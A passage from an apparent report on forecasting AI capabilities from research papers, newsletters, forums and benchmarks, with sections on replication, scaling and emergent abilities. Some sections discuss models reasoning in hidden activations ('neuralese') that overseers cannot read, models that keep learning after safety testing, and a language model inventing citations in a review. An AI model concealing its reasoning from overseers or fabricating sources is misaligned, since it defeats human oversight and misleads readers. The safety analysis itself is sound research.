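Ajith and colleagues had a language model sort 240 of the weaker predictions by type of error. The most common errors were in the subject or the intended use, ahead of errors in keywords. Mistakes about subject or use are serious for someone trying to foresee a capability, because a technique for checking medical advice and one for writing malware could build on the same papers.

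The researchers also chained their forecasting methods together to simulate a whole year of AI papers six times. The program predicted teams and the earlier work they would use, and GPT-5 wrote the abstracts. The simulated teams and references were more varied than the real ones, but the simulated papers were less varied and grew more alike over the year. Someone using such a simulation to look for surprises would probably find too few.

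### Three ways to miss a combination

A monitor's list of candidate pairs may not include the right one. Gu and Krenn left out any two-word phrase that appeared in fewer than nine papers, so a technique from last month's preprint would have been missing from their network. The topic-pair test in PreScience dropped 15,967 pairs for having too few papers, and none of these systems ranks all the possible triples. No monitor's list can include a technique that a company has kept secret. Adding more concepts would catch some of these cases but would also produce many more false alarms.

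The pair may instead have been on the list but too far down for anyone to notice. In the small network above, language models and robot control share no neighbours, so they rank last on one of the two scores, yet researchers have since combined them many times. Better ranking would help, as would having more people read the list. But the unusual combinations that Uzzi and colleagues found in highly cited work are likely to rank low in any system that has learned what researchers normally do.

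A monitor may also foresee a combination without foreseeing its effect. An analyst could correctly predict that researchers would train language models with human feedback and still not know whether the result would be a slightly better summariser or a product that millions of people use. Much of the effect remains hard to predict even once the paper is finished. When the PreScience systems were given a new paper's abstract and its authors' records, their predicted citations had a correlation of at best 0.44 with the actual number after a year, and the most highly cited papers were the hardest to predict.

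A monitoring team that keeps its old lists, including the low-ranked pairs, can check afterwards why it missed a combination. If the pair was missing from the list, the team needs a wider list, and if the pair was ranked 40,000th, it needs a better ranking. If the pair was near the top and everyone dismissed it, neither change would have helped, and somebody would have had to build the combination and test it.

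## Reading papers for warning signs: newsletters, forums and language models

A person who reads a paper can notice things that a program counting keywords or links cannot, for instance that a method would make a common safety test useless. People worried about AI have shared such observations in newsletters and forums for about a decade.

Jack Clark, one of Anthropic's founders, writes Import AI, a newsletter that he says runs on arXiv and feedback from readers. In *Import AI 448*, from early 2026, he covers four arXiv papers and a blog post and explains why each one matters. He picks the papers himself and gives no rule for choosing them. One of them is about estimating sea ice from a satellite, and few people searching for dangerous capabilities would have found it.

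In another of the papers, researchers at ByteDance and Tsinghua University trained an existing language model on 6,000 programming tasks and gave it tools for writing and testing code for graphics chips. Clark points out that others had repeatedly improved models this way over the previous year. The model's code ran faster than a standard compiler's on 92% of the hardest tasks in a benchmark, which Clark took as a sign that AI would speed up its own development. That inference is reasonable, but he could draw it only after the researchers had combined the model, training and tools and shown that the result worked.

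Clark's own predictions are usually too vague to score. He writes that "in a couple of years we might expect" AI agents to build systems like the sea-ice one unaided, but he gives no probability. The blog post he covered, by the forecaster Ajeya Cotra, is easier to check. In January 2026 Cotra predicted that by the end of the year AI agents would complete about half of the software tasks that take people 24 hours. METR soon estimated that Claude Opus 4.6 could already do this for 12-hour tasks, and Cotra raised her forecast to more than 100 hours. She learned that her first forecast was too cautious from tests of a released model, not from a paper.

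The researcher Rohin Shah started the Alignment Newsletter in 2018, and it ran until 2022. He and a few colleagues summarised new work on alignment (getting AI systems to do what people intend) and usually added a short opinion. They mostly judged whether an argument held up, and seldom predicted what AI would be able to do by a given date.

The most systematic readers are probably the team behind Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety 2025*, which sorts about 800 links into some 70 research agendas. According to its *Methodology*, the team collected every arXiv paper with "AI alignment", "AI safety" or "steerability" in its title or abstract, all papers by about 120 safety researchers, a year of forum posts, and links that other readers had shared. A language model filtered some 3,300 candidates, and people then went through what remained by hand because the automated passes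 had left things out.

The model may also have added false details. A commenter from AE Studio, whose work the review covers, reported that the review invented titles for three of the studio's outputs and listed a critique that did not exist.

The review maps safety research and is not meant as a forecast. It leaves out tests of general capabilities, and its search would miss a paper on a new training method unless the paper mentioned safety or someone on the team's lists had written or shared it. This makes the search a poor filter for early warning, because people who invent training methods often have no reason to mention safety.

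Zvi reads much more widely. One of his weekly digests from October 2026 has 30 sections, on subjects from chip prices to job losses, but no section on new training methods. Google and Meta had just released new models, and he planned a full report on either model's capabilities only if it proved good enough or people discussed it enough. He opened prediction markets on whether he would write the reports. Those markets will be easy to score, but they only forecast his own writing. Waiting for discussion is a sensible way to ration his time, but it means his readers mostly hear about capabilities other people have already noticed.

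On LessWrong, a forum popular with AI safety researchers, any member can post a link to a paper and others can vote on it. The forum's page on *AI capabilities* shows 7 points for a July 2025 link to a paper on energy-based transformers, which refine an answer over several steps, and 87 for a link to PaLM-E, a Google model for controlling robots. The votes reflect members' interest at the time. Predictions appear in longer posts and their comments, and some are precise enough to score.

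### Models that keep learning

In continual learning, a model keeps learning after its release. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* compares today's language models to the man in the film *Memento*, who cannot form new memories and tattoos clues on himself. A model can consult notes, but to update the model itself, a developer normally has to retrain it on both old and new material.

One group of papers that worried readers describes test-time training, in which a small neural network inside the model trains on each piece of input as it arrives. This stores some of what the model reads in the network's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour. Readers inferred that such a model might learn from experience, perhaps with much less data than current models need.

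In their forum series *Implications of Continual Learning for LLM Agents*, Subramani and Arike considered how continual learning would affect safety. Developers test a model before release and assume that it will stay roughly the same, but it might behave differently after months of learning in deployment. It could also learn dangerous knowledge that its developer had removed from the training data, and bad habits could spread between copies that shared a memory. Continual learning would also have some benefits, since memories in plain text would give overseers more to read. In a 2026 conference talk, *In-context learning can mitigate catastrophic forgetting*, Chan likewise warned that many evaluation and alignment techniques assume that a model does not change.

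These are warnings about what would follow if continual learning worked, and they give no date. They can still help people who design safety tests start thinking about models that keep learning before any exist.

Progress since then has been partial. Subramani and Arike consider current models very weak at continual learning, but point out that early forms already exist. Coding agents, for example, keep notes in text files and read them in later sessions. Somebody watching only for papers on updating weights would have missed this, because it needs no new training method. Cursor, which makes a coding tool, has also updated its model's weights using data from users' sessions, as often as every five hours. Clark reports that the start-up Noeri has raised $110 million to build on research that includes test-time training, but has released few technical details.

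It is also unclear what would count as success. In October 2025, traders on Manifold, a prediction market site, put the chance of a "yes" on *Will there by a major breakthrough in LLM continual learning before 2027?* at 40%. The market's rules sensibly exclude a paper that only claims a very good result, but they allow a model that learns better from the text in front of it, even if it forgets everything afterwards. Subramani and Arike's definition requires updates that persist, so the market could resolve to "yes" on an advance that they would regard as a weak form of continual learning at best.

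### Reasoning in hidden activations

Many current models work through a problem in text before they answer, and people can read that text for signs of deception. A model could instead do this work in its hidden activations, the numbers it computes between input and output. Some safety researchers call this "neuralese" and worry that people couldn't read the reasoning directly.

In mid-2025 Sapient, a laboratory in Singapore, published the Hierarchical Reasoning Model (HRM), which has a slow module for planning and a fast one for detailed steps. Both run repeatedly before the model gives an answer. HRM has only 27 million parameters (adjustable weights), whereas leading language models have hundreds of billions or more. Fortune (2025) reports that it outperformed systems from OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepSeek on tests including ARC-AGI, a collection of visual puzzles in which the solver works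 out a rule from a few examples. One of its developers credited the change in architecture.

LessWrong readers soon found reasons for caution. One looked through the code and concluded that Sapient had probably trained HRM on the worked examples from the puzzles it was tested on. He didn't consider this cheating, but it made HRM's 40% score less impressive, since another team had scored 20% on the same puzzles by training on one puzzle at a time. Another reader thought HRM's small size unremarkable because AlphaZero, DeepMind's board game program, also has roughly 23 million parameters and plays only the game it trained on.

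ARC Prize, which runs the puzzles, then did its own tests of HRM. *The Hidden Drivers of HRM's Performance on ARC-AGI*, published on 15 August 2025, found that much of the performance came from an "outer loop", in which the model repeatedly refines its answer. Sapient had said little about this loop in its paper. ARC Prize also found that HRM did well mostly by memorising solutions to the particular puzzles in the test, and that it did about as well with an ordinary transformer in place of its two-speed design.

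The score was real, but the feature that had attracted the most attention contributed little to it. A reader could not have known this from the abstract alone. Reading the code gave reason to suspect this, but confirming it took experiments. One forum commenter thought the refinement loop sounded a little like neuralese, but wasn't very worried because he doubted that the method would work in large models. Researchers published more papers on related designs in October and December 2025.

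### Scoring the forum's forecasts

A LessWrong user called testingthewaters drew on both lines of research in *I am worried about near-term non-LLM AI developments*, posted around the end of July 2025. The user cited HRM, test-time training, energy-based models and the project that trained on single puzzles, and estimated a chance of about 75% that somebody would release a new kind of language model before 1 February 2026. The model would have to be at least as good as GPT-4 with at most a tenth of the parameters, continue this line of research, and not be adapted or distilled from an existing model.

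Commenters objected that there were no HRM results in language, mathematics or programming. One argued that if HRM had worked easily for language, its developers would already have shown that. Another asked how often promising architectures go on to work at scale, but nobody in the thread supplied a base rate. The user testingthewaters relied instead on the size of the claimed gains, and estimated that HRM used 3,700 times fewer parameters than OpenAI's o3-mini. That figure is based on a guess that o3-mini has about 100 billion parameters.

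Erik Jenner, an AI safety researcher, commented that the prediction was weaker than it looked. GPT-4 was rumoured to have 1.8 trillion parameters, so a model with 180 billion would have been small enough to satisfy it. Ordinary open models with about 70 billion already seemed to Jenner roughly as good as the original GPT-4. Whether the prediction came true therefore depended almost entirely on what counted as "inspired by" this research. He suggested requiring a model 100 or 1,000 times smaller, or one that used less than 10% of its training compute on conventional training before release.

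ARC Prize's tests and the release of GPT-5 soon made testingthewaters less confident in the forecast, though not in the broader concern about neglected research. On 2 January 2026, a forum post called *2025 in AI predictions* marked the forecast "False". testingthewaters pointed out that the deadline was still a month away, and the scorer edited the entry. But the closest candidate testingthewaters could name was a test-time training paper, and there was no evidence that its method would reach GPT-4's level. Nobody appears to have released a qualifying model by the deadline.

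| Forecast | Probability | Result |
|---|---|---|
| New kind of small model matches GPT-4 by February 2026 (testingthewaters) | about 75% | Apparently wrong |
| HRM-based model under 100 billion parameters does so (market) | 12%, later 9% | No such model known |
| Language model matches GPT-4 with a tenth of the parameters by 2026 (a commenter) | "I'd expect" | Already true, on Jenner's estimate |
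| Major continual learning breakthrough before 2027 (market) | 40% in October 2025 | Runs to the end of 2026 |
| Significant new frontier architecture by the end of 2026 (market) | 28% in May 2026 | Runs to the end of 2026 |

A common way to score such forecasts is the Brier score, the squared difference between the stated probability and the result (1 if the event happened, 0 if it didn't). Lower is better. The 75% forecast scores 0.56, and a forecast of 12% scores 0.014. The comparison is slightly unfair because Manifold's question *Will a GPT-4 level efficient HRM based language model be released* required a model based on HRM itself, which was less likely. One miss is also weak evidence about a forecaster, since someone whose 75% forecasts are well calibrated will still be wrong a quarter of the time.

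The third forecast in the table, that a much smaller model would be as good as GPT-4, was correct, but it came true through steady improvements to ordinary transformers. Anyone who wanted to know when such a model would run on cheap hardware was better off following those improvements than watching for a new architecture. The outcome of the last market in the table, Manifold's *Will there be a significant advancement in frontier AI model architecture*, will show whether a new architecture matters at the frontier over a somewhat longer period.

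### Whether to publish a watchlist

A commenter called Mikhail thought the post should not have named promising techniques. He argued that LessWrong is public and that people who build AI read it. He didn't mind anyone warning that other architectures might work, but he thought a person with unusually good intuitions about which ones would work should keep them private, because publishing them leaves less time to prepare.

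testingthewaters replied that everything in the post was already well known. HRM was all over X, test-time training was a pinned post on a large Reddit forum, and the single-puzzle project had reached the front page of Hacker News. The aim was to show a trend and stop safety researchers from concentrating only on current language models.

This answer is a good one for each paper on its own, but a watchlist's value lies in its selection of papers. Even if developers learn nothing new from a list because they have read the same papers, it can still help safety researchers, who have less time to follow capability research. The danger grows with the list's accuracy. A forecaster who was right most of the time would give developers valuable advice, while developers who followed a list of mostly false alarms would waste experiments. The forecasts tested so far are closer to a list of mostly false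 alarms, which weakens both the case for secrecy and the case that such lists help people prepare.

One compromise is to publish a warning without the details that would help someone build the system. *Thoughts on sharing information about language model capabilities*, written at the request of a team that tested GPT-4 and Claude, defends sharing information about capabilities and acknowledges that this is controversial among people concerned about AI risk. The team published a description of its tests but left out the transcripts and the details of the agents it had built. People who maintain a watchlist could similarly describe the consequence to prepare for, such as models that change after release, and send the list of papers only to those who need it.

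Governments might be suitable recipients. In 2021 Clark and the policy researcher Jess Whittlestone proposed that governments build the capacity to measure and monitor what AI systems can do. More recently, researchers at GovAI and the University of Oxford, whose paper Clark summarised, listed 14 measures of how far companies have automated AI research, including efficiency gains and how companies divide their computing power. They suggest that governments set up confidential reporting, perhaps with figures combined across the industry. Such reports would cover work that never reaches arXiv, though industry totals would not show which technique was responsible.

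This monitoring is particularly important to anyone who hopes to control AI through its hardware. A commenter on testingthewaters's post, whose organisation campaigns for a treaty on AI safety, noted that limits on chips would be much harder to enforce if a new method needed far less computing power. He proposed estimating how much computing power a dangerous system would need and looking for controls that don't depend on hardware.

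### Can language models read for us?

Nobody can read 40,000 new papers a month, but language models might be able to. *ForeSci* (Tian, Yin and colleagues, 2026) tests how well they judge where AI research is heading. Its 500 tasks cover language-model agents, further training of language models, systems that look up documents, and image generation. For each task, a system receives papers published before a cut-off date, most often 30 September 2025, and has no access to the web. *ForeSci* then compares the system's answer with targets drawn from later papers.

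The tasks are split equally among predicting which of several research directions will gain momentum, identifying the main obstacle in a field and what removing it would make possible, ranking research plans, and choosing the best conference for a project. Choosing a conference has little to do with early warning. Most of the other tasks have a horizon of six months, and a few have a horizon of three.

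The researchers tested four language models in five set-ups: alone, with a search of the earlier papers, and inside three agent systems that gather and weigh evidence in several steps. They scored the answers from 0 to 1 in four ways. Factuality measures how well an answer's individual claims match those drawn from later papers. Future-target alignment measures whether the main conclusion matches what happened, and traceability whether earlier papers support the key decisions. Persuasiveness is a program's estimate of how convincing human reviewers would find the answer. Averaged over the four models, the results were:

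| Set-up | Factuality | Future-target alignment | Traceability | Persuasiveness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 0.57 | 0.62 | – | 0.60 |
| Model with search | 0.58 | 0.62 | 0.54 | 0.63 |
| Agents (average of three) | 0.59 | 0.64 | 0.59 | 0.65 |

The agents supported their conclusions better than the models with search did, but their conclusions were only slightly more accurate than those of a model alone. ARIS had the best traceability of the three agents but the lowest alignment. A government office that judged such reports by how well they cited the literature could easily trust the wrong report.

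Tian and colleagues call the problem "evidence-decision decoupling". In one example, an agent ranking research plans cited good evidence that tools for testing physically embodied AI were immature, and therefore ranked work on such testing last. According to the later papers, the lack of good tests was the most urgent problem, so the work belonged at the top. The answer scored 0.89 for traceability and 0.20 for alignment.

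Agents also confused symptoms with causes, answered at the wrong level of detail, recommended the wrong kind of action, or misjudged how mature a field was. In a sample of one model's answers, the size of these errors had a correlation of −0.61 with alignment. Part of that correlation results from the method, because the researchers measured the errors by how far an answer departed from the reference answer.

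An extra check before the final answer raised factuality by 0.05 and alignment by 0.03 on average, mostly by improving the worst answers. For questions about obstacles, for example, the agent had to separate the failures it observed from their immediate mechanism and underlying cause. The gain in alignment is about as large as the agents' advantage over a model alone.

The main comparison includes neither human experts nor a simple rule such as choosing the fastest-growing direction, so it is hard to know how good a score of 0.64 is. The tasks also exclude developments that nobody could reasonably have inferred from the earlier papers. This makes the test fair, but a monitor worried about surprising combinations would most want to know about those developments.

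### Predicting how an experiment will turn out

A language model could also help by predicting whether a proposed method will work before anyone runs the experiment. Wen and colleagues tested this in *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (2025). They took pairs of ideas with the same goal from conference papers, such as two ways of getting around a model's safeguards, and asked language models which had performed better on a set of benchmarks. OpenAI's o3 did no better than the 50% expected from guessing, even with help from a search of earlier papers. A version of GPT-4.1 that the researchers trained on about 6,000 other pairs, with a similar search, chose correctly 77% of the time.

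They also recruited 25 human experts for a comparison on language-processing research. The experts were right 48.9% of the time, which is close to chance, while the trained system was right 64.4% of the time. On unpublished ideas, the system scored 63.6%. This suggests that models can learn to predict, to some degree, which methods will work from descriptions that experienced researchers find hard to judge. Researchers have since studied the question outside AI, and Tian and colleagues cite SciPredict, a 2026 benchmark of questions about experiments in the natural sciences.

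Choosing the better of two ideas is much easier than finding the few that matter among thousands. If only one idea in 1,000 were important, a system that correctly classified 77% of the important ideas and 77% of the unimportant ones would still raise about 300 false alarms for every important idea it found.

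## Why a published technique seldom shows how capable the next system will be

A technique can outperform the alternatives tested in its own paper and still make no difference to any system that people use. For a new capability to follow, the result has to replicate, and the technique has to work in a much larger model alongside that model's other methods. A developer also has to adopt it, and users have to notice a difference.

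The percentages below are invented, and each applies only to the papers that passed the step before.

| Step | Illustrative chance of passing | Papers left out of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| The result replicates | 50% | 500 |
| It holds at larger scale | 40% | 200 |
| It works alongside other methods | 50% | 100 |
| A developer adopts it | 30% | 30 |
| Users notice a difference | 20% | 6 |

On these numbers, 0.6% of promising papers lead to a capability that users notice. Even if each step had an 80% chance of success, two-thirds of the papers would fail at some step. A monitor who had confirmed that one technique replicates and scales could raise the estimate for that technique from 0.6% to 3%. If the papers were independent, the chance that at least one of the year's 1,000 would pass every step is more than 99%, so the monitor could be almost certain that some paper would lead to a noticeable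 capability without knowing which one.

### Few changes survive a fair test

Researchers have proposed many changes to the transformer, so it is a good subject for testing whether published results replicate. In *Do Transformer Modifications Transfer Across Implementations and Applications?* (2021), Narang, Chung and colleagues rebuilt more than 40 of these changes in one codebase. They trained each in a model of roughly 223 million parameters and compared it with an ordinary transformer on language understanding, summarisation, question answering and translation. Most of the changes brought no meaningful improvement.

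To check whether they had implemented the changes incorrectly, the researchers wrote to the creators of 12 techniques, and all six who replied confirmed that the new implementation was correct. The researchers also tried 25 other configurations of one promising design, the Universal Transformer. Only two beat their first attempt, and neither matched the ordinary transformer.

Most of the changes that did help were minor, made the model larger or slower, or had been developed in the same codebase. A technique's success may therefore depend as much on details of the code as on the idea in the paper. Two of the minor changes, SwiGLU and RMSNorm, have since become standard in open models such as Llama. The test was a useful guide to those two, but they are easy to pick out in hindsight, and they make training somewhat better rather than adding a new ability.

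Zhao, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Most Transformer Modifications Still Do Not Transfer at 1–3B*, repeated the exercise with 19 newer changes in models of 1.2 billion parameters, scoring each model on 12 benchmarks. The scores of three training runs of the unmodified model, which differed only in random starting point and data order, had a standard deviation of about 0.2 percentage points. Many published gains are hardly larger than that. Six changes beat the unmodified model by more than two standard deviations, but even if none of the 19 had any real effect, there would be a 62% chance of at least one looking significant. After a correction for this, two improvements remained. One of them failed to train in all three attempts at 3 billion parameters.

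This result somewhat understates the value of the changes, because Zhao, Lu and colleagues chose the 19 changes themselves and did not tune the settings for each one. The seven promising changes that finished training at 3 billion parameters all still beat the ordinary model, but their order changed considerably. A combination of two known changes ranked seventh in the smaller model and first in the larger one, although a single run per method can't establish the ranking. The smaller experiment was therefore more useful for identifying changes that might help than for predicting which would help most.

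### Gains that grow with scale

A technique that greatly improves a large model can also show little benefit in a small experiment. Researchers often measure a training method by its compute-equivalent gain. If a new method reaches the same performance as the old one with a tenth of the computing power, the gain is 10.

In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to account for an earlier estimate that better algorithms had made language model training 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. They tested the main innovations on small models and found a combined gain of less than tenfold. When they added estimates from other papers, the total was still less than 100-fold.

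They think most of the gap comes from techniques whose gains grow with computing power. Performance here means loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, and lower is better. Suppose the reducible part of the loss falls as C^(−α) with the old method and C^(−β) with the new one. The new method's gain is then proportional to

C^(1 − α/β)

If β is larger than α, the gain grows with computing power. With α = 0.08 and β = 0.10, for example, a 100,000-fold increase in computing power makes the gain ten times larger.

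Gundlach and colleagues found this pattern when they compared the transformer with the long short-term memory network (LSTM), the design it largely replaced. The transformer needed about an eighth of the LSTM's computing power to reach a modest level of performance, and one twenty-ninth to reach a more demanding level. Extrapolating to the computing power of 2023, they estimated a gain of about 350-fold, or 72% of all the progress they could account for (on a logarithmic scale). Adding a second change, a better rule for dividing computing power between a larger model and more training text, raised the combined share to 88%.

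These figures are extrapolated far beyond the experiments, in which no model had more than 29 million parameters. A better-tuned LSTM might also narrow the gap. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), the source of the earlier estimate, considered gains of this kind and judged them negligible. But the direct comparison at two levels of performance is fairly good evidence that the transformer's advantage grew, even if the figure of 350 is far off.

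A monitor would have trouble spotting some important techniques early because, as Gundlach and colleagues point out, they may look modest in small experiments. They add that some techniques could even do harm at small scale and help at larger scale. Attention residuals, a 2026 change to how a transformer's layers pass on information, may be an example. The change lowered accuracy by 6 points when Zhao, Lu and colleagues tried it in a model with 1.2 billion parameters, but its developers report benefits in a much larger model.

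*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) accepts the finding about scale and illustrates it with an extreme case, in which capability equals

min(A, T) × T

where A is the quality of the algorithms and T is computing power. If both are 10, capability is 100. A brilliant paper that raises A to 100 changes nothing at first. Once computing power doubles to 20, capability is 400 instead of 200. In such a world the decisive paper might sit on arXiv for years, and someone who watched only for new papers would miss the moment when it began to matter. The same work offers another explanation for the pattern, which is that researchers looked for algorithms suited to large models because companies were building large models. If so, a limit on computing power might lead them to find good methods for small ones.

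Carefully run small experiments are more useful than their reputation suggests. In *Small-Scale Experiments*, Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) trained models of 4 to 34 million parameters and tried to predict the loss of models up to 268 million. Their success depended mainly on how many combinations of settings, such as the learning rate, they tried at each size. They saw no regular trend with four combinations but got an accurate one with 256. The smallest models train in under an hour on a single graphics chip, so a monitoring team could do this for a few flagged techniques. Language models that predict experimental results might help the team choose which techniques to test.

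Small errors grow when researchers extrapolate with this method, so Lourie, Cho and colleagues recommend using it for questions such as which of two designs improves more with size. The method also assumes that the training data stay the same, and they expect research on the data to need different techniques.

### Combination, adoption and use

Techniques usually help less in combination than their separate gains suggest. When Gundlach and colleagues put all the changes they had tested into one model, it improved on an LSTM by a factor of 7.9, but multiplying the separate gains would have given 21.7. A monitor who combined the gains claimed in a year's papers would therefore expect far more progress than the techniques could deliver together.

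There is less evidence on adoption, because companies seldom disclose what they use. Narang and colleagues observed that few of the changes they tested had spread widely. A developer can also have good reasons to reject a technique that works. For example, one change that Narang and colleagues tested improved several scores but made training almost 40% slower.

Even after a company adopts a technique, users may notice little. According to an estimate that Gundlach and colleagues cite, the computing power behind notable models has grown about 4.1-fold a year. At that rate, a technique that doubles efficiency puts a company about six months ahead of where it would otherwise be. This is valuable to the company, but its customers see the next model arrive somewhat sooner or cost somewhat less. By contrast, training a model to follow instructions makes it much more useful without making its initial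 training more efficient, so a monitor that ranked papers by efficiency would overlook it.

### The dispute over sudden abilities

Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) argued in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* that some abilities do not improve gradually as models grow. If so, a monitor may not be able to predict them by measuring small models and extrapolating. They called an ability emergent if it is absent in smaller models and present in larger ones. GPT-3 models, for example, scored close to zero at three-digit addition until they reached 13 billion parameters, and then did much better.

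Techniques can also be emergent, helping only models above a certain size. Asking a model to reason step by step did not beat ordinary prompting until models had roughly 100 billion parameters. Training on instructions hurt models with 8 billion parameters or fewer, although another team soon got it to work in smaller models of a different design. Someone who had tested either technique only on small models might well have dismissed it.

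Experts can also misjudge why a model failed. GPT-3 did no better than chance at judging whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, and its developers suggested that its architecture or training objective might be the cause. Wei and colleagues report that Google's PaLM later did better than chance at 540 billion parameters, without the architectural change that GPT-3's developers had proposed.

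Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023), arguing that sudden abilities appear because of the researcher's choice of metric. Suppose a model must get all 50 steps of a task right to pass. If its error rate per step falls steadily from 10% to 5%, 2% and 1%, its success rate on the whole task rises from 0.5% to 8%, 36% and 61%. A researcher who scored only whole tasks would see a sudden ability where step-by-step scores would show steady progress.

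If this reply is right, a monitor could get an earlier warning by switching to a finer measure. The jump still matters, though. Writing a working program and carrying out a successful attack are whole tasks, so the people affected may experience a sudden change even when the underlying improvement is smooth.

Scoring explains only some of the jumps. Wei and colleagues had already found that on six tasks, small models were making improvements that the scores did not show. They also noted that jumps occur in classification tasks, where partial credit is not at issue. Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, found that some abilities appear only once a model's loss falls below a threshold, whether or not the metric is continuous. If they are right, a developer could watch for that threshold during training, but would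 first have to know where it was, and measuring models above it would not help with that.

In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) offer an explanation that partly supports both sides. They trained hundreds of small models to add numbers, varying only the random seed among models of the same size, and tested them on longer numbers than they had trained on. At many sizes, the models split into a group that succeeded and a group that failed. The share that succeeded rose gradually with size, but anyone who trained only one model at each size could see a sudden jump. The split remained when the researchers used a continuous measure of error.

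Researchers found a similar split in a real language model with 500 million parameters when they reset its final layers and retrained it 80 times. Some copies learned to answer multiple-choice questions in the right format and others did not, while a model three times as large learned the format reliably. This is weaker evidence about the largest models, which companies cannot afford to train hundreds of times.

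If chance matters at that scale too, a monitor should forecast a probability instead of a threshold. Suppose each training run had a 30% chance of producing a given ability. Any one company would probably miss it, but if five companies each did one run, there would be an 83% chance that at least one would get it. A test of one company's model would then be weak evidence about its competitors' models.

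*Understanding AI from the Inside*, a November 2026 review, concludes that metrics account for some reported jumps, but that researchers also see sharp transitions in continuous measures and inside models during training. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that experts still disagree about how unpredictable these jumps are. The safest course for a monitor is to use fine-grained measures where they exist and still test every large new model directly.

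### Why loss is easier to predict than abilities

A developer can often predict a large model's loss quite well before training it. A common formula is

L(p, d) = ε + ζ/p^ι + η/d^κ

where p is the number of parameters, d is the amount of training text, and ε is the loss that would remain however large both became. The researchers estimate the other constants from smaller models.

Loss behaves regularly partly because it averages over an enormous amount of text. An ability that matters to users may affect very little of that text. If one word in 10,000 tested arithmetic, and a model halved its loss on those words alone, its average loss would fall by only about 0.005%. *Capability Salience Vector* (2025) makes the related point that models with the same average loss can perform differently on particular tasks because the average weights every word fragment equally.

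To predict a model's score on a multiple-choice test, a forecaster also has to know how the probabilities of the wrong answers will change with scale, another difficulty, which Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024) identified in *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* Suppose a model gives the right answer a probability of 30% and the most likely wrong answer 25%, so it answers correctly. If a larger model gives them 40% and 45%, its loss on the right answer is lower, but it gets the question wrong.

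In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) checked how often task scores follow a simple trend as loss falls. Only 18 of 46 tasks from an earlier study (39%) did. On the others, scores jumped, fell, varied too much, showed no trend, or rose and then fell. Results also depended on the set-up. Scores on one common-sense test followed a clean trend in one study and an irregular one in another, which used fewer answer choices and differed in other ways.

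Changes to the model can also make loss a poor guide to ability. When Zhao, Lu and colleagues replaced a central part of the transformer with a method called sigmoid attention, loss was only 2.4% worse, but average accuracy on the benchmarks fell by 16 points. A paper that reported only loss would have made the change look nearly harmless.

Training after the initial phase can instead raise abilities, so a forecaster who relies on earlier models may underestimate the next one. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) cites studies in which such training drew out latent abilities, so that models with similar amounts of computing power varied widely in ability. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) had language models compare the answers of older and newer models to predict how capable the newer ones were. The method generally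 worked half a year ahead, but it underestimated the mathematical ability of the reasoning models of early 2025.

### When each source becomes informative

| Source | Earliest useful moment | What it can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Preprint | When arXiv posts it | A method that worked in its authors' own experiments |
| Released code | With the preprint or later, if at all | Whether the result replicates and survives cheap tests |
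| Internal training run | During training, before release | Loss at full scale and the first signs of particular abilities |
| Evaluation before release | Once a trained model is ready for testers | What the finished model can do on the tasks they choose |
| Public use | On release | What many people can do with it, using their own prompts and tools |

An ability that needs a very large model can first appear in an internal training run. Developers may get some warning during the run. *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* (2026) predicted when language models would form induction heads, a mechanism for continuing patterns that appeared earlier in a text. Another change inside the model came a median of 975 training steps before the mechanism formed, and the timing of the two had a correlation of 0.977. But the researchers knew which mechanism they were looking for, and nobody has such a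 precursor for most of the abilities that worry governments.

Abilities that depend on instruction training, tools or a secret combination of methods may not appear until the company has put the whole system together. Evaluators can find them before release if they have enough time and think of the right tasks. Other abilities become visible only when people try something new with an existing model. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives the example of models that suddenly became much better at adding large numbers once people prompted them to work step by step.

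The order in the table applies to techniques that begin as preprints. When a company invents a technique itself, the internal run comes first and the preprint comes last, if at all, so evaluators embedded in the company could know about a new ability months before arXiv readers do.

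## Past capability advances compared with the papers that preceded them

A capability that now seems to follow obviously from earlier papers may not have looked that way when those papers appeared. For each advance below, it helps to know when researchers posted the techniques behind it, when someone posted a paper combining them, and when people outside the laboratory first saw the result. A fair comparison also has to cover what a growth detector would have flagged and what a careful reader could have said at the time. It should include some popular techniques that led to little, because any forecasting method would look good if tested only on famous successes.

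### Pictures from noise

Jascha Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues posted the idea behind diffusion models in March 2015, in *Deep Unsupervised Learning using Nonequilibrium Thermodynamics*. They added noise to images in many small steps until only noise was left, and trained a network to undo each step. The network could then start from pure noise and produce a new image. For several years, few researchers took up the idea.

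Jonathan Ho, Ajay Jain and Pieter Abbeel revived it in June 2020 with *Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models*. If x₀ is the original image and ε is random noise, the image after t steps is

x_t = √a_t · x₀ + √(1 − a_t) · ε

where a_t falls from nearly 1 to nearly 0 as t rises. The network sees x_t and has to guess ε, and training reduces the squared error of its guesses. This simple recipe gave excellent scores on a standard collection of tiny images, 32 pixels across. It did not let anyone ask for a particular picture in words.

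Generating images from text required a link between language and images. On 5 January 2021, OpenAI announced CLIP, a model that provided such a link by learning to match images with their captions. The same day, it showed images from the first DALL-E, which generated them from written descriptions without using diffusion. After that, anyone could have predicted that text-to-image generation would improve, but not which technique would improve it.

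By the summer of 2021, the artist and programmer Katherine Crowson was sharing code that used CLIP to steer a diffusion model. A monitor that read only papers would have missed this for about half a year. On 20 December 2021 two research groups posted papers on text-guided diffusion, OpenAI's GLIDE and a paper on latent diffusion, which saves computing power by working on a compressed version of the image. GLIDE worked best when the network guessed the noise twice, once with the text and once without, and then exaggerated the difference:

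guess = guess without text + w × (guess with text − guess without text)

A larger w makes the picture follow the text more closely, at some cost in variety.

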